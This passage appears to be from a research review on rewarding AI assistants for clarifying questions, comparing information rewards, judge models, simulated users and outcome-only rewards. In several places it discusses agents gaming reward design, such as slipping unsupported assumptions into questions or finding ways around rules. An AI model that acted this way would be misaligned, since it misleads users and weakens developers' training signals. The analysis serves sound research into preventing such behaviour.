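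When the patient replies, the agent multiplies the earlier probability of each diagnosis by the likelihood of that reply from a patient with that disease. This helps keep its beliefs coherent. For example, if a scorer rated "yes" to the aisle seat equally likely from morning and evening travellers, its belief would stay at 60%. But a language model supplies these likelihoods, and its figures for "yes" and "no" may not add up to 100%. If they don't, both answers can still raise the probability of the guess.

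Wong and colleagues tested the agent on 469 cases in which it could see only the patient's demographics and main symptom. Its top diagnosis was correct 5.7 percentage points more often than that of a simpler agent, which asked the first question it thought of. It asked slightly fewer questions than the simpler agent (8.96 per case, compared with 9.81), and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was smaller (16 points, compared with 37). Both agents were forbidden to reveal their guesses, so the improvement must come from the other parts of the method. Neither agent received any training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model in training would find a way around the rules.

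Hiding the guess doesn't prevent presuppositions. In one published case, the agent asked, "Did the vomiting occur before or after the chest pain started?" This question names no diagnosis but presupposes that the patient vomited. It was probably fair, because the agent had just asked about vomiting. A ban on all presuppositions would be too strict, since good follow-up questions build on what the user has already said.

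The ban on revealing the guess also rules out honest confirmation questions. That matters little in medicine, because patients usually can't confirm a diagnosis, but a traveller can easily confirm a flight. A better rule for the travel assistant would be to assume only what the user has said. A judge model could check each question against the conversation and penalize any assumption it couldn't find there.

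Existing penalties target other faults. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to clarify research requests, penalizes questions that repeat earlier ones, stray from the subject or restate the request. The aisle-seat question does none of these. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) gives a turn full marks for format if it asks exactly one question and half marks if it asks two, to stop agents from asking many questions in the hope that one succeeds. This could encourage presupposing questions, because a question that settles both the flight and the seat counts as one.

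A general judge of question quality may not help either. Deng and colleagues trained one version of their model on a judge's ranking of its questions for quality and relevance. On retail tasks, it matched the version trained on the information reward, with 18.3% success. On airline tasks, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% without clarifying questions. The judge's instructions didn't mention unsupported assumptions, so a judge asked only to check for them might do better.

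The developer could instead change the simulated user. Li and colleagues tell their simulated user to answer only the one thing the assistant asks, in under 20 words, which discourages it from correcting a wrong assumption. Adding an instruction to correct false assumptions would expose more wrong guesses during training. But the simulated user should object only about as often as people do, so that the assistant doesn't learn to treat silence as stronger evidence of agreement than it is. Researchers would first have to measure how often people object.

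### Reward only the outcome

The simplest remedy is to drop the information reward and score only the result, so the assistant gets no reward for making a scorer more certain. Individual questions can still be judged this way. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation after each candidate question, scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model to prefer the questions that score higher. In the example with one question, "Morning or evening?" would score 80% and the aisle-seat question 60%.

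The main argument against this approach is that agents may hardly learn to ask. With neither the information reward nor the bonus for asking, Li and colleagues' agent asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous requests, and its F1 was 0.683. The bonus alone raised these figures to 76.3% and 0.744. Adding the information reward raised F1 by only another 0.05, which a developer worried about presupposing questions might reasonably give up. But when a smaller model was trained without the information reward, its F1 after asking fell almost to zero, even though it asked about as often. Kong and colleagues also object that outcomes often provide no signal early in training, when every attempt at a task fails in the same way.

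Outcome rewards also don't discourage wording that has no effect on the result. "Shall I book an aisle seat?" and "Shall I book an aisle seat on your morning flight?" lead to the same bookings, so training on outcomes neither encourages nor discourages the guess that the flight is in the morning. A model that already words its questions this way could keep doing so. The rewarded outcome also has to depend on what the user wanted. Wan and colleagues' baseline tutor had no information reward, but its grades didn't take the students' preferences into account, and they report that training for a high grade made the tutor adapt less well to its students.

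*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a judge that scores the final answer and records which items on a checklist of missing details the assistant's questions addressed. This gives credit for individual questions without measuring anyone's certainty. Li and colleagues object that the method doesn't scale because every request needs its own checklist. It can also still reward presupposing questions if the judge counts "your morning flight" as addressing the flight time. To prevent this, the judge could give credit only when the user's reply states the missing detail.
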